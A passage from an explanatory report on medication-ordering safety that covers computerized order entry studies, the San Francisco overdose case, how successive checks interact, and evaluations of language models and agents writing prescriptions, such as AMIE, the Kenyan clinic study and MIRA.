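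A year later, clinical errors were 36% below the paper rate. Potentially harmful errors had only returned to roughly the paper rate, at 3.4 per 100 orders compared with 3.7. Wrong routes and wrong frequencies had fallen by more than half, but duplicate treatments were still 48% more common than on paper. The one-year comparison wasn't randomised, because every ward had switched by then.

Newer reviews mostly show this pattern too. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (2025) covers 12 studies of decision support, alerts and online teaching for physicians, and concludes that they reduce errors more than usual care does. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites one recent review that found fewer prescribing errors in hospitals and another that found fewer errors and adverse drug events in emergency departments.

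### Why errors fall more reliably than harm

The simplest reason is that injuries are rare. At the Boston rate of 4.69 per 1,000 patient-days, a full 30-bed ward would have about four preventable injuries a month, so a study needs many wards or many months to tell a real drop from chance. At the Australian hospital, expert panels found harm from prescribing errors in only 21 patients, 11 whose orders were written on paper and 10 treated in the first 70 days of order entry. The panels were certain in only four cases that the error had caused the harm.

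Most medication errors do no harm. Nuckols and colleagues cite a study of six hospitals in which about 20% of them led to an injury. If order entry mostly prevents harmless errors, such as a blood pressure tablet scheduled an hour late, the error count falls but patients fare no better. In two of the pooled studies, errors instead increased after the switch to order entry while injuries fell. Nuckols and colleagues suggest that the software may have added low-risk errors, such as duplicate orders from order sets, while preventing dangerous drug interactions, or that it may have made errors easier to find.

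Some harm also starts after the prescriber has placed the order. *A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting* cites a large study in which 56% of the errors behind preventable injuries arose at ordering, 6% at transcription, 4% at dispensing and 34% at administration. Better ordering does little to prevent administration errors, such as a nurse programming an infusion pump incorrectly.

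Order entry also causes errors, and at the Australian hospital these made up a larger share of the most dangerous errors than of the moderate ones. Dose errors are a particular concern in children. In another study of hospitalised children, described on PSNet, order entry reduced serious errors that nobody caught. It did not reduce dosing errors or total injuries from drugs, even though the system had features designed to prevent wrong doses.

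### Two children's hospitals, opposite results

Deaths are easier to count than injuries. Two US children's hospitals reported opposite changes in mortality after installing order-entry systems built on Cerner software.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) covers 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced order entry, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after. Adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the introduction (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

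Mortality probably rose because treatment was delayed, not because children got the wrong drugs. Staff had been able to write orders while a sick child was still on the way, but after the change they had to wait until the child arrived. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that physicians spent more time entering orders and less with patients, and that drugs once kept at the bedside now had to come from the pharmacy. The hospital had also made the whole switch in six days.

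The second hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, started using order entry in 2007. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that its adjusted mortality fell by 20% over the next 18 months, although the confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst says the hospital learned from Pittsburgh and other early users, customised the software heavily and monitored 32 indicators, including deaths.

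Longhurst suspects that patients benefited because they got urgent drugs, scans and blood tests sooner, and because physicians could read nursing notes without walking to the bedside. He doesn't credit the medication checks; harm from drugs was already rare at Stanford and did not change significantly.

Results from a third hospital, in Seattle, support the idea that the way a hospital introduces the software matters. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in its children's intensive care unit over 13 months. The hospital had studied the earlier problems and prepared standard order sets to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the software, and told physicians and nurses to keep talking face to face.

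Each of the three was a before-and-after study at a single hospital, and Pittsburgh's five months of follow-up didn't cover a full year of seasonal illness. But in both the Pittsburgh and Stanford explanations, order entry can affect survival by changing how quickly patients are treated. A study that counts only wrong orders would miss a death caused by a correct order that arrived too late.

### Errors that order entry made easier

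In the same year as the Pittsburgh study, *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) listed 22 kinds of error that order entry made easier. The team, led by the sociologist Ross Koppel, interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia and surveyed 261 junior doctors about the previous three months.

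| Problem | How it leads to an error | Junior doctors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sizes look like doses | The screen lists 10 mg because the pharmacy stocks 10 mg units, and a doctor takes that as the usual low dose | 73% used the screen to find a low dose |
| Old orders keep running | Cancelling is a separate task, and one patient's drugs may fill 20 screens | 51% cancelled a drug hours late |
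| Antibiotics lapse | Renewal reminders are stickers on a paper chart that doctors seldom open | 83% saw an unintended gap |
| Patients look alike | Names appear in small type, and not on every screen | 55% had trouble telling whose order they were writing |
| The system goes down | Doctors have to wait and enter orders again | 84% had orders delayed |

Other problems came from the software's rigid rules. If a doctor asked for a drug "tomorrow" at 7 a.m. and an intern entered the order after midnight, the patient waited an extra day. One transplant patient's anti-rejection drug wasn't on the formulary, so the order went into a separate part of the system. It never reached the pharmacy, and nobody noticed for six days.

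Koppel's survey quickly drew objections. According to Chin (2005), in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*, the software's maker, Eclipsys, said that it no longer sold this system and that the successor fixed many of the faults. Bates (2005), in *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors*, made the more important objection that the survey measured doctors' perceptions instead of counting errors. It also left out the errors the software prevented, so it couldn't show whether order entry made patients safer or less safe. Bates said his own group had counted both the errors the software caused and those it prevented, and had found a net reduction of more than 80%.

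Bates was right on that question, and Koppel and colleagues had acknowledged that they couldn't compare order entry with paper. But Koppel told Chin that newer systems had brought new errors, and later evidence supports him. At the Australian hospital, which installed its system more than a decade later, Raban and colleagues found that technology-related errors made up 31% of the errors with at least moderate potential for harm just after the launch and 43% in the fourth year. Wrong doses, duplicates and orders sent to the wrong place are also the most common problems in *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 reported errors.

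Both sides agreed that hospitals have to keep repairing the software. Bates wrote that his hospital had made thousands of changes to its system, some to deal with errors the system had caused, and that he wished it had spent more on this work. Many repairs are small. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* recommends putting the most common option first in a menu and building complicated orders in advance. Staff interviewed for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, described adding alerts for high-risk drugs and making important information easier to see. A more fundamental change is that current systems can show interaction warnings to the prescriber, whereas in Philadelphia only the pharmacy's computer had them.

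### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic condition that caused repeated infections, and he regularly took one tablet of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The hospital gave him 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter, a physician at the same university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

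The tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient doctors use to calculate the dose. Because the boy weighed less than 40 kg, hospital policy required a dose based on weight. A junior doctor entered 5 mg per kilogram, and the software multiplied this by his weight of 38.6 kg to get 193 mg. No tablet matched that amount, so the pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead.

The doctor typed 160, but the field was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight, 38.6 kg, and converted the resulting 6,176 mg to 38½ tablets. *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, from The Doctor Weighs In, traces the problem to how the hospital had configured the EHR for children's orders.

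The order then passed four more checks:

1. **The alert.** The software warned the doctor about the dose, and she dismissed the warning. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) blames the large number of trivial alerts, and software that didn't distinguish a huge overdose from a minor discrepancy. No hard stop blocked the order.
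2. **The pharmacist.** The order came back as the correction that the pharmacist had requested, so he expected to see 160 mg. He also dismissed an alert. The hospital's own investigation, as KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) describes it, found that his pharmacy was too busy and prone to distractions.
3. **The robot.** A machine picked the tablets, sealed them in bar-coded packets and sent them to the ward, as the blog Rough Type recounts. It could count 38½ tablets correctly but had no way to judge whether anyone should take them. Ophthalmology Business (2017) repeats Wachter's point that a person counting them out might have asked a question.
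4. **The nurse.** Brooke Levitt was working on an unfamiliar ward and had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or into a vein. According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), she thought the dose seemed large but didn't want to bother the busy head nurse. She scanned the barcode, and the screen confirmed 38½ tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study, and gave him the tablets.

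He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

The barcode scan did the most to settle the nurse's doubts, but it only checked the tablets against the order, and the order had the wrong dose. The robot had the same limitation. The pharmacist knew enough to catch the error, but he thought he was looking at his own correction. His first intervention had created the opportunity for the error, since 193 mg would have been a harmless dose.

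A hard stop on the total dose would probably have prevented the overdose, because it would not have depended on anyone's attention or on information the software lacked. The case was extreme, but a study summarised by PSNet found that many other antibiotic overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms after alerts were overridden.

### The arithmetic of successive checks

Two checks in a row stop fewer errors than their separate success rates suggest if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose prescribers write 10,000 orders and 300 are wrong. Alerts alone would stop 40% of the wrong orders, and pharmacists alone would stop half. After the alerts, 180 wrong orders remain. If pharmacists stop half of those, 90 reach the next stage, but if they tend to miss the same errors as the alerts, they stop fewer than half and more than 90 get through.

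The general formula is:

errors remaining = wrong orders × (1 − share stopped by alerts) × (1 − share of the rest stopped by pharmacists)

The last term is easy to get wrong when pharmacists and alerts catch many of the same errors. A hospital might test its pharmacists on a typical mixture of 300 wrong orders, find that they catch 150, and put one half into the formula. But if 105 of those 150 are among the 120 that alerts would have stopped anyway, the pharmacists catch only 45 of the 180 that alerts miss, or a quarter. Then 135 wrong orders get through, rather than the 90 calculated using one half.

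Two checks are likely to miss the same error when they use the same data. If the recorded weight is out of date, the dose calculator and the dose alert will both use the wrong weight, and so will a pharmacist who relies on the screen. Two checks can also miss the same error because people rely on each other. Doctors in Koppel's study saw allergy warnings only after they had placed an order, and some left allergy checks to the pharmacists. If the pharmacist assumes that the prescriber has considered the warning, both may fail to look at it properly.

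Interception rates after signing may be lower than either assumption. At the Australian children's hospital, Westbrook and colleagues found signs in the records that staff had noticed 9.3% of clinical errors when orders were on paper and 17.3% a year after the switch to electronic ordering. If pharmacists and nurses together stopped only 17.3% of the 180 errors, about 149 would remain. But 17.3% is probably a low estimate of the interception rate, because staff may have noticed other errors without recording it and many of the errors were minor.

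The same formula applies when an AI system writes the orders. Suppose it makes 150 errors where human prescribers make 300, but its errors look more plausible, so the checks catch a smaller share of them. If alerts stop 20% of the errors, 120 remain, and if pharmacists then stop a quarter of those, 90 reach the next stage, as many as in the first human example. An AI system that made more errors than humans could still harm fewer patients if its errors were obvious, such as a missing unit or an impossible route.

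For the same reason, a second language model may add little as a checker if it misreads notes in the same way as the model that wrote the order. A hospital would need to measure how many of the first model's errors the second one catches, not how well it does on errors in general.

### One AI order, check by check

Suppose an AI system reads that a 78-year-old man has a new blood clot in his leg and drafts an order for 80 mg of enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, every 12 hours. He weighs 80 kg. The US label gives 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours as a standard treatment dose, so the calculation is correct.

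But his blood creatinine is 3.0 mg/dL. The usual formula for kidney function gives (140 − 78) × 80 ÷ (72 × 3.0), or about 23 mL per minute. Below 30, the labeled dose drops to 1 mg per kilogram once a day, because the kidneys clear the drug too slowly. The order therefore gives him 160 mg a day instead of 80 mg. He already takes apixaban, another anticoagulant, and the two together could cause serious bleeding.

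The order is valid but inappropriate. Whether anything stops it depends mostly on what data each check receives.

| Check | Likely result | What it needs to stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Structured fields | Pass: the drug, dose, route and frequency are all ordinary | Nothing would help, as the fields are valid |
| Pre-filled dose | Pass: the standard template also gives 80 mg every 12 hours | A template that changes with kidney function |
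| Order set | Depends on its design | A kidney-adjusted option and a prompt to stop other anticoagulants |
| Formulary | Pass: hospitals commonly stock enoxaparin | A restriction tied to kidney function |
| Dose alert | Pass: 1 mg per kilogram is within the usual range | A limit that changes with kidney function |
| Kidney alert | Could stop the 12-hourly dose | A recent creatinine result, age, sex and weight |
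| Interaction or duplicate alert | Could stop the combination | Apixaban as a coded entry in the current drug list |
| Pharmacist | Could catch both problems | The blood test, the drug history and time to read them |
| Nurse | May pass: the syringe matches the order | A record showing that he also takes apixaban |

The kidney alert is the check most likely to catch the wrong dose, if the hospital has turned it on. The interaction alert is less dependable, because it would miss apixaban that the patient brought from home and that a doctor mentioned only in the admission note. A pharmacist could find it in the note, and so could the AI system if it can read notes.

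Even a successful alert may fix only part of the problem. If the kidney alert appears and the AI system or the prescriber changes the order to 80 mg once a day, the dose is now right for his kidneys and the alert disappears, but he would still be taking two anticoagulants. If the doctor meant to replace apixaban with enoxaparin, someone also has to cancel the apixaban and time the first injection so that the two drugs don't overlap. In many systems that cancellation is a separate order, which is how some of the patients in Philadelphia received both an old drug and its replacement.

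## How safe are AI medication recommendations written in free text?

When a language model answers in prose, a clinician has to decide whether the advice is right and then enter it as an order. Models from 2023 made several mistakes in a typical intensive-care regimen, and tests of newer models have had mixed results. At a network of Kenyan clinics, physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of AI responses. In a later comparison there, clinicians with AI made fewer treatment errors than those without it.

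### Results from older models

In the fall of 2023, Chase and colleagues ran the intensive-care test that produced the 250 mL saline recommendation, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They showed each model one solved case as a guide, then seven new cases with the patient's history, test results and current drugs, and asked for an updated drug list. Seven critical care pharmacists, who didn't know which model had written which list, marked every drug "continue" or "discontinue".

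The pharmacists found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per list, depending on the model, and would have continued only 55% to 67% of the drugs. They saw at least one potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their reviews of GPT-4's lists and 57.1% of their reviews of Claude 2's.

These figures sound worse than they are. Most of the "errors" were choices that the pharmacists would have improved but that wouldn't necessarily harm anyone, such as a blood pressure drug taken twice a day when a once-daily one would do. Across all seven of GPT-4's lists, the median pharmacist counted 29 errors but only one overt mistake. The percentages for life-threatening advice are also based on 49 reviews per model (seven cases, each read by seven pharmacists), not 49 different regimens. For GPT-4, the eight reviews that reported such advice covered only three cases, and most reviews of those cases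 reported none. For Claude 2, however, every case had at least one review that reported a life-threatening recommendation.

These old models usually matched drugs with plausible doses and routes but didn't consistently account for the particular patient.

Henry, Xu and colleagues set GPT-4o a narrower task in *Large language models management of medications*. In the summer of 2025, when the model was already a year old, they gave it the names of 38 drugs, one at a time and without any patient details, and asked for an order sentence with the dose, route and frequency. Two pharmacists found 25 of the sentences (65.8%) free of errors. Six had a drug error and eight had a confusing or non-standard abbreviation, including the invented "QIDAC", which would mean four times a day with meals.

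Most of the drug errors were mismatches between the product and the instructions. For example, the model wrote "bupropion 150 mg" twice a day without specifying "sustained-release". That order is normal for the sustained-release version of this antidepressant, but the immediate-release version has no 150 mg tablet and must be taken three or four times a day. In another sentence, the model left out the strength of latanoprost, an eye drop.

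GPT-4o made such mistakes partly because it couldn't reliably identify which products exist. When Henry and colleagues asked it for every US formulation of 290 drugs, it gave a complete and correct list for 138 of them. It left out 358 real formulations and listed 330 that don't exist. A third experiment tested whether it could tell if a list of three to six drugs contained an interaction. It averaged 54.7% correct without a web search and 69.2% with one. But on lists with no interaction, searching lowered its median score from 100% to 40%, which suggests that a model that finds more real interactions by searching may also report more false ones.

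### AMIE and the RxQA test

AMIE is a Google research system that holds text conversations with patients. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) extended it from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. One part of the system talks to the patient. Another searches a library of clinical guidelines, writes four draft plans and merges them into one. The software makes the second part follow a fixed outline and cite guidelines for its recommendations, so the plan is more structured than ordinary chatbot prose, but a clinician would still have to turn it into an order.

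The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India. Patient actors played each of 100 scenarios twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, with three text-chat visits each time. Specialists rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

| Specialists' rating of treatments | Visit | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise enough | 1 | 94% | 67% |
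| Precise enough | 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Precise enough | 3 | 91% | 70% |
| Appropriate | 2 | 85% | 71% |

AMIE's treatments were significantly more precise than the physicians' at every visit, but significantly more appropriate only at the second. A precise plan is easier to convert into an order because the clinician doesn't have to fill in the gaps, but it can still specify the wrong treatment, such as 250 mL of 23.4% saline. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the physicians, who typed their plans into a questionnaire. In a clinic, an order form would have prompted them for the dose, route and frequency, and often filled these in.

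To test drug knowledge separately, Palepu and colleagues built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from US drug labels and the British National Formulary, the UK's standard drug reference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model drafted the questions, and pharmacists in each country corrected them and rated their difficulty. On the easier questions, with drug information available, AMIE scored 73.8% and the physicians 67.4%. AMIE also scored higher on the harder questions, even though the physicians received the relevant label for each question and AMIE had to find the information itself.

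RxQA is hard by design, which helps explain why scores were below 75% even on the easier questions. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini couldn't answer correctly without the label. AMIE runs on Gemini models, so this selection probably also lowered its scores without reference material. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often AMIE would make a mistake on an ordinary prescription.

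Multiple-choice questions are also easier in one respect, because the right answer is always among the options. *Google DeepMind's AI Co-clinician Tops the RXQA Drug Knowledge Benchmark*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, reports that a newer Google system beat other leading models on open-ended questions. Such questions are closer to what a doctor would ask, but they still test knowledge rather than orders for patients. Nature Asia's summary of the published AMIE study reports the researchers' view that AMIE needs more work before clinical use.

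### Newer models and competing products

Potassium is a demanding test for a dosing model because both too much and too little can disturb the heart's rhythm. *Don’t stop the heart* tested GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, on potassium cases. Its average accuracy was 45%. When the researchers gave it a dosing guideline, accuracy rose to 65% and errors fell from 165 to 104. The remaining errors were most often in the dose and in other treatments the patient needed at the same time.

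GPT-5-Chat expressed high confidence in every answer, with or without the guideline, so a doctor who checked only the low-confidence answers would have checked none.

More recent models may be better at identifying when a drug doesn't suit a patient. An updated version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) tested four newer models on 100 invented patient profiles. Each model was given extracts from official product information and had to judge whether a particular drug was suitable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right about the effect of the patient's other illnesses 94% of the time, and the open model Llama 4 Scout was right 91% of the time.

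All four models also scored well on pregnancy, breastfeeding and genetics, but few patients had such a risk, so a model could score well by answering "suitable" almost every time. The study also calculated macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare cases as much weight as common ones. For genetics, three of the four models had a macro-F1 of about 0.49, roughly what a model would get if it never recognised a genetic risk.

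Many doctors use specialised medical products instead of general chatbots. OpenEvidence, one of the most popular, says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence gave wrong doses for a heart drug, one of them dangerously high, and answered a question about miscarriage with research that didn't apply. These examples show that a widely used product can make serious dosing errors, but not how often it makes them.

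In October 2026, Doximity, a US company best known for its professional network for physicians, released a comparison of dosing advice. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports that Doximity's dose-verification tool outperformed general-purpose models, which the company described as rife with errors. Doximity has an obvious interest in that result because it sells AI products to more than 190 health systems and has made reliability a large part of its pitch, according to Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*.

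The result could still be right. A product made for checking doses may well beat a general chatbot at that job, and the potassium study shows how much a dosing reference can help. But the size of the advantage depends on the questions the testers ask and how they grade the answers, so an independent group would need to repeat the comparison.

In another comparison, researchers at NYU Langone Health found that the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 100 questions from physicians, some of them about medications, better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI did (summarised in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*). Both companies objected, and JMIR reports that OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction. The study didn't include Doximity's product, so the two results don't directly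 contradict each other.

Researchers from Stanford and Harvard have tested the current generation more independently with NOHARM, a set of 1,100 clinical scenarios in ten specialties. It penalises both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions, with more weight on severe errors. Doximity says that its assistant came first for safety, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, while AMBOSS says that its own product had the highest score on the main measure, 86.15%. Both claims may be true, because different products can lead on different measures.

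NOHARM's results on omissions matter more for prescribing than its rankings do. Fortune (2026) reports that 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. The benchmark covers clinical advice in general, but if drug advice follows the same pattern, most of the danger comes from what the model leaves out, such as the blood test that should accompany a new drug. Missing items are also harder to notice than wrong ones, as they are in order sets.

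### What happened in Kenyan clinics

Most of these tests used invented cases, and none of them shows what clinicians do with the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 16 outpatient clinics that Penda Health, a private network, runs in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. They could click a button in the patient's record to send their de-identified notes to GPT-4o, which returned advice as text. They could then change their plan or ignore the advice.

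Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. They classed 37 of these as major safety concerns. Clinicians adopted the potentially harmful advice in 67 final notes, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In one case, a clinician followed the advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. Follow-up reviews found no patient who suffered harm as a result.

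The advice also removed or reduced a risk that was already in the clinician's notes in 118 visits (8.0%). The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but the detailed results show that the advice removed the risk in 67 visits and only reduced it in the other 51.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. The difference is worrying, but it may exaggerate how easily GPT-4o misled clinicians. When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who simply keeps the original plan counts as acting on an endorsement, whereas acting on helpful advice usually requires changing the plan. One reviewer also accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

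In 362 visits, clinicians kept a risky plan despite useful guidance from GPT-4o. They may have done so partly because some of its other suggestions were impractical, such as drugs that weren't on the local formulary. In a parallel study, clinicians said that poorly matched responses had reduced their confidence in the tool. Giving the model the clinic's drug list might therefore have prevented unsuitable suggestions and made clinicians more likely to follow the useful ones.

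The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were safer with the tool than without it. Before the AI gave any advice, 37% of the notes contained a safety concern, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

Penda Health and OpenAI, which makes the model, later compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who either had or didn't have a redesigned version. Clinicians with AI made 13% fewer treatment errors. This is better evidence of the overall effect, because it counts the errors that the advice introduced as well as those it prevented. However, the new version ran in the background and flagged possible problems to the clinician, more like an alert than a consultation, so the study is weaker evidence about free text. The 13% is a relative reduction in errors that physicians found in the records, and doesn't measure how many patients avoided harm.

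### Which errors could a structured form stop?

How much an order form helps when a clinician enters a model's advice depends on the kind of mistake.

| Kind of error | Example | Could a structured form stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | An antibiotic the patient doesn't need | Rarely, unless the drug is off the formulary or restricted |
| Wrong product | An immediate-release bupropion tablet of 150 mg | Yes, if the menu lists only real products |
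| Wrong dose or frequency | 250 mL of 23.4% saline | Sometimes, with a limit or a pre-filled dose |
| Missing field | Eye drops with no strength | Yes, if the field is required or comes with the product |
| Ambiguous wording | "QIDAC" | Yes, unless the wording ends up in a free-text note |
| Ignored patient fact | A full dose for someone with failing kidneys | No; this takes an alert with the right data, or a person |
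| Omission | No blood test ordered with a new drug | No, though an order set can include it |

The GPT-4o order sentences are the strongest evidence for structured forms. A form would have removed all the abbreviations. It would also have prevented four of the six sentences with drug errors, by offering only real products, calculating the number of tablets and requiring a reason for an as-needed drug. The other two sentences listed the blood pressure drugs diltiazem and hydralazine twice a day instead of three or four times. A form would probably allow this, although a pre-filled frequency would make the right schedule more likely. By this count, a good form could have prevented 11 of the 13 faulty sentences.

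An order form would have helped much less with the Kenyan advice, because it can't detect that a patient with a viral infection doesn't need an antibiotic. Reviewers found an inappropriate medication in 54 of the harmful responses and an unsafe dose in only 6. The clinicians' own notes showed a similar pattern, with 272 inappropriate medications and 61 unsafe doses.

The difference comes from the task, so results from one kind of test are a poor guide to the other. Henry and colleagues told the model which drug to use and asked it to write the order, so it could only make mistakes in the details that a form controls. In Kenya, the model had to advise on a patient, and most of its harmful drug advice concerned the choice of treatment.

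Some dosing errors are also valid entries on an order form. Bayati, one of the researchers behind the MEDIC system, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that language models "aren't penalized much during their training" for small errors such as writing "daily" for "weekly". Both words are on the frequency menu. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. The form stops this error only if someone has removed "daily" from the options for methotrexate in arthritis or added a hard stop.

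If the form accepts an error, the clinician who reads the prose is the next check, but may not reliably catch it. The physician Sam Ashoo writes in the newsletter article *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that a growing body of research suggests doctors often miss errors in AI-generated medical information. The Kenyan results are consistent with this, even allowing for the endorsements.

A form can also remove a clue that something is wrong. A pharmacist would notice and question "bupropion 150 mg" written without "sustained-release", which might prompt a phone call and a second look at the patient's history. That second look could reveal epilepsy, and doctors shouldn't give bupropion to someone with epilepsy because it can cause seizures. If the model has to choose from a menu, it will order a real tablet with a matching strength whether or not bupropion is safe for the patient, and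 nothing about the order itself would look unusual.

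## How do AI agents perform when they place structured orders?

In simulated patient records, AI agents fill in most fields of a drug order correctly but often fail to complete the larger clinical task. A physician who reviewed orders from MIRA, an agent tested on emergency cases, found that 97.6% of the orders had the right numeric dose. In PhysicianBench, where agents also have to search the record and write notes, the best of 12 models completed 46% of the tasks. Neither test reproduced the alerts, formulary or pharmacist review that an order would go through in a hospital.

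### How an agent fills in an order

An agent usually works through FHIR, the data standard that outside software uses to read from and write to an EHR. To look something up, such as the patient's latest creatinine, the agent's software sends a GET request, and the server returns the matching entries. To place an order, it sends a POST request containing a new entry, which FHIR calls a MedicationRequest if the order is for a drug.

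The language model writes the name of a tool and a value for each of the tool's fields. Conventional software turns this into a request, sends it to the server, and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next.

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, describe MIRA, which places orders in this way. The study appeared in Nature in June 2026. Its supplement, Kather's *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, reproduces the agent's instructions, which include this sample order for an antibiotic:

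| Field | Entry | What the tool accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Ceftriaxone | Any text |
| Dosage text | 1 g IV every 24 hours | Any text |
| Dosage value | 1 | A number |
| Dosage unit | g | Text, with no fixed list |
| Period | 24 | A whole number |
| Period unit | h | One of 7 units |
| Frequency | 1 | A whole number |
| Route | Intravenous | One of 33 routes |

Three fields set the timing. A frequency of 1, a period of 24 and a unit of h mean once every 24 hours. A drug given every eight hours would have a period of 8. The software then adds the patient, the date, the requester and the medical codes.

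When a field has a fixed list of options, the software restricts what the model can write. A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token masking makes invalid entries impossible by ruling out any token that couldn't lead to a listed option. For example, if the model has begun a route with "Intra", it can continue to "Intravenous" or "Intramuscular", which are both on the list, but not to "Intravein".

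Masking doesn't ensure that the model picks the correct entry, since intramuscular and intravenous are both valid. If the model picked d for days instead of h for hours, the tool would accept the ceftriaxone order with a dose every 24 days.

MIRA's closed lists cover tests much better than drugs. Three of its 11 tools offer 246 codes for blood tests, 28 for urine tests and 176 for microbiology. MIRA also searches a catalogue of 85,257 operations and other procedures, which make up nearly all of the "more than 85,000 options" in the paper. It has no such catalogue for drugs. The model writes a drug's name, and software looks up the code in RxNorm and other dictionaries when it places the order. Masking therefore can't stop MIRA from ordering a strength that no manufacturer makes. If the model writes only "bupropion", the code may identify the ingredient but not the specific tablet.

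### What MIRA got right and wrong

Ferber and colleagues built 574 cases from the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lungs. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and used o1-preview for planning. Both are older OpenAI models. In each case, MIRA interviewed a patient played by a language model, then ordered tests, made a diagnosis, ordered treatment and admitted the patient.

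Two groups of physicians, ten people in all, each covered the same 311 cases in the same simulation, using a screen that resembled a hospital's. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of the cases, compared with 78.1% for the group made up entirely of board-certified physicians.

A board-certified physician used the histories, test results and scans of 56 patients to review 468 prescriptions that MIRA had written for them.

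| Field | Correct | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage text | 99.8% | 1 |
| Dosage value | 97.6% | 11 |
| Dosage unit | 98.3% | 8 |
| Period | 99.6% | 2 |
| Period unit | 99.8% | 1 |
| Frequency | 99.1% | 4 |
| Route | 96.8% | 15 |

These percentages apply to single fields, but one wrong field can make a whole prescription wrong. The 42 wrong entries affected between 3.2% of prescriptions, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 9%, if each was in a different prescription. The study doesn't report the actual share. MIRA wrote about eight prescriptions per patient, so even 3.2% is roughly one faulty prescription for every four patients.

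Route had the most errors, although it was one of only two fields with a closed list. All 15 wrong routes were valid entries.

The model's prose was more accurate than its coded fields. The physician faulted only one text instruction, so at least 10 of the 11 wrong doses accompanied text that the physician accepted. In some of these orders, the text may have contradicted the coded dose, as it did in some prescribers' orders at Partners HealthCare. The study doesn't report how the physician marked blank fields, so in other orders the dose field may have been blank.

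Kather's supplement reproduces one patient's list of 31 drugs exactly as MIRA entered it, apart from the names. Eight entries lack at least one coded field, most of them probably because the original hospital record was incomplete. In another entry, the text reads "6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime", but the coded fields give 6 mg once a day. Software that calculated the daily dose from the coded fields would get 6 mg instead of 14 mg.

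The 468 prescriptions include drugs that patients already took at home. MIRA mostly had to copy these from the simulated patient's answers. Ferber and colleagues don't report separate accuracy figures for new treatments, where the agent had to choose the drug and dose itself.

### Safety and choice of treatment

The physician also screened the treatment of the 56 patients for six dangers: serious drug interactions, doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, allergies, drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, unsafe opioid prescribing and duplicate treatment. The physician found no cases of the first five. This is encouraging, but 56 patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors. The physician could rate a case "likely safe" if nothing in the record contradicted that, so missing allergy information would count in MIRA's favour, much as missing data can keep an alert from appearing.

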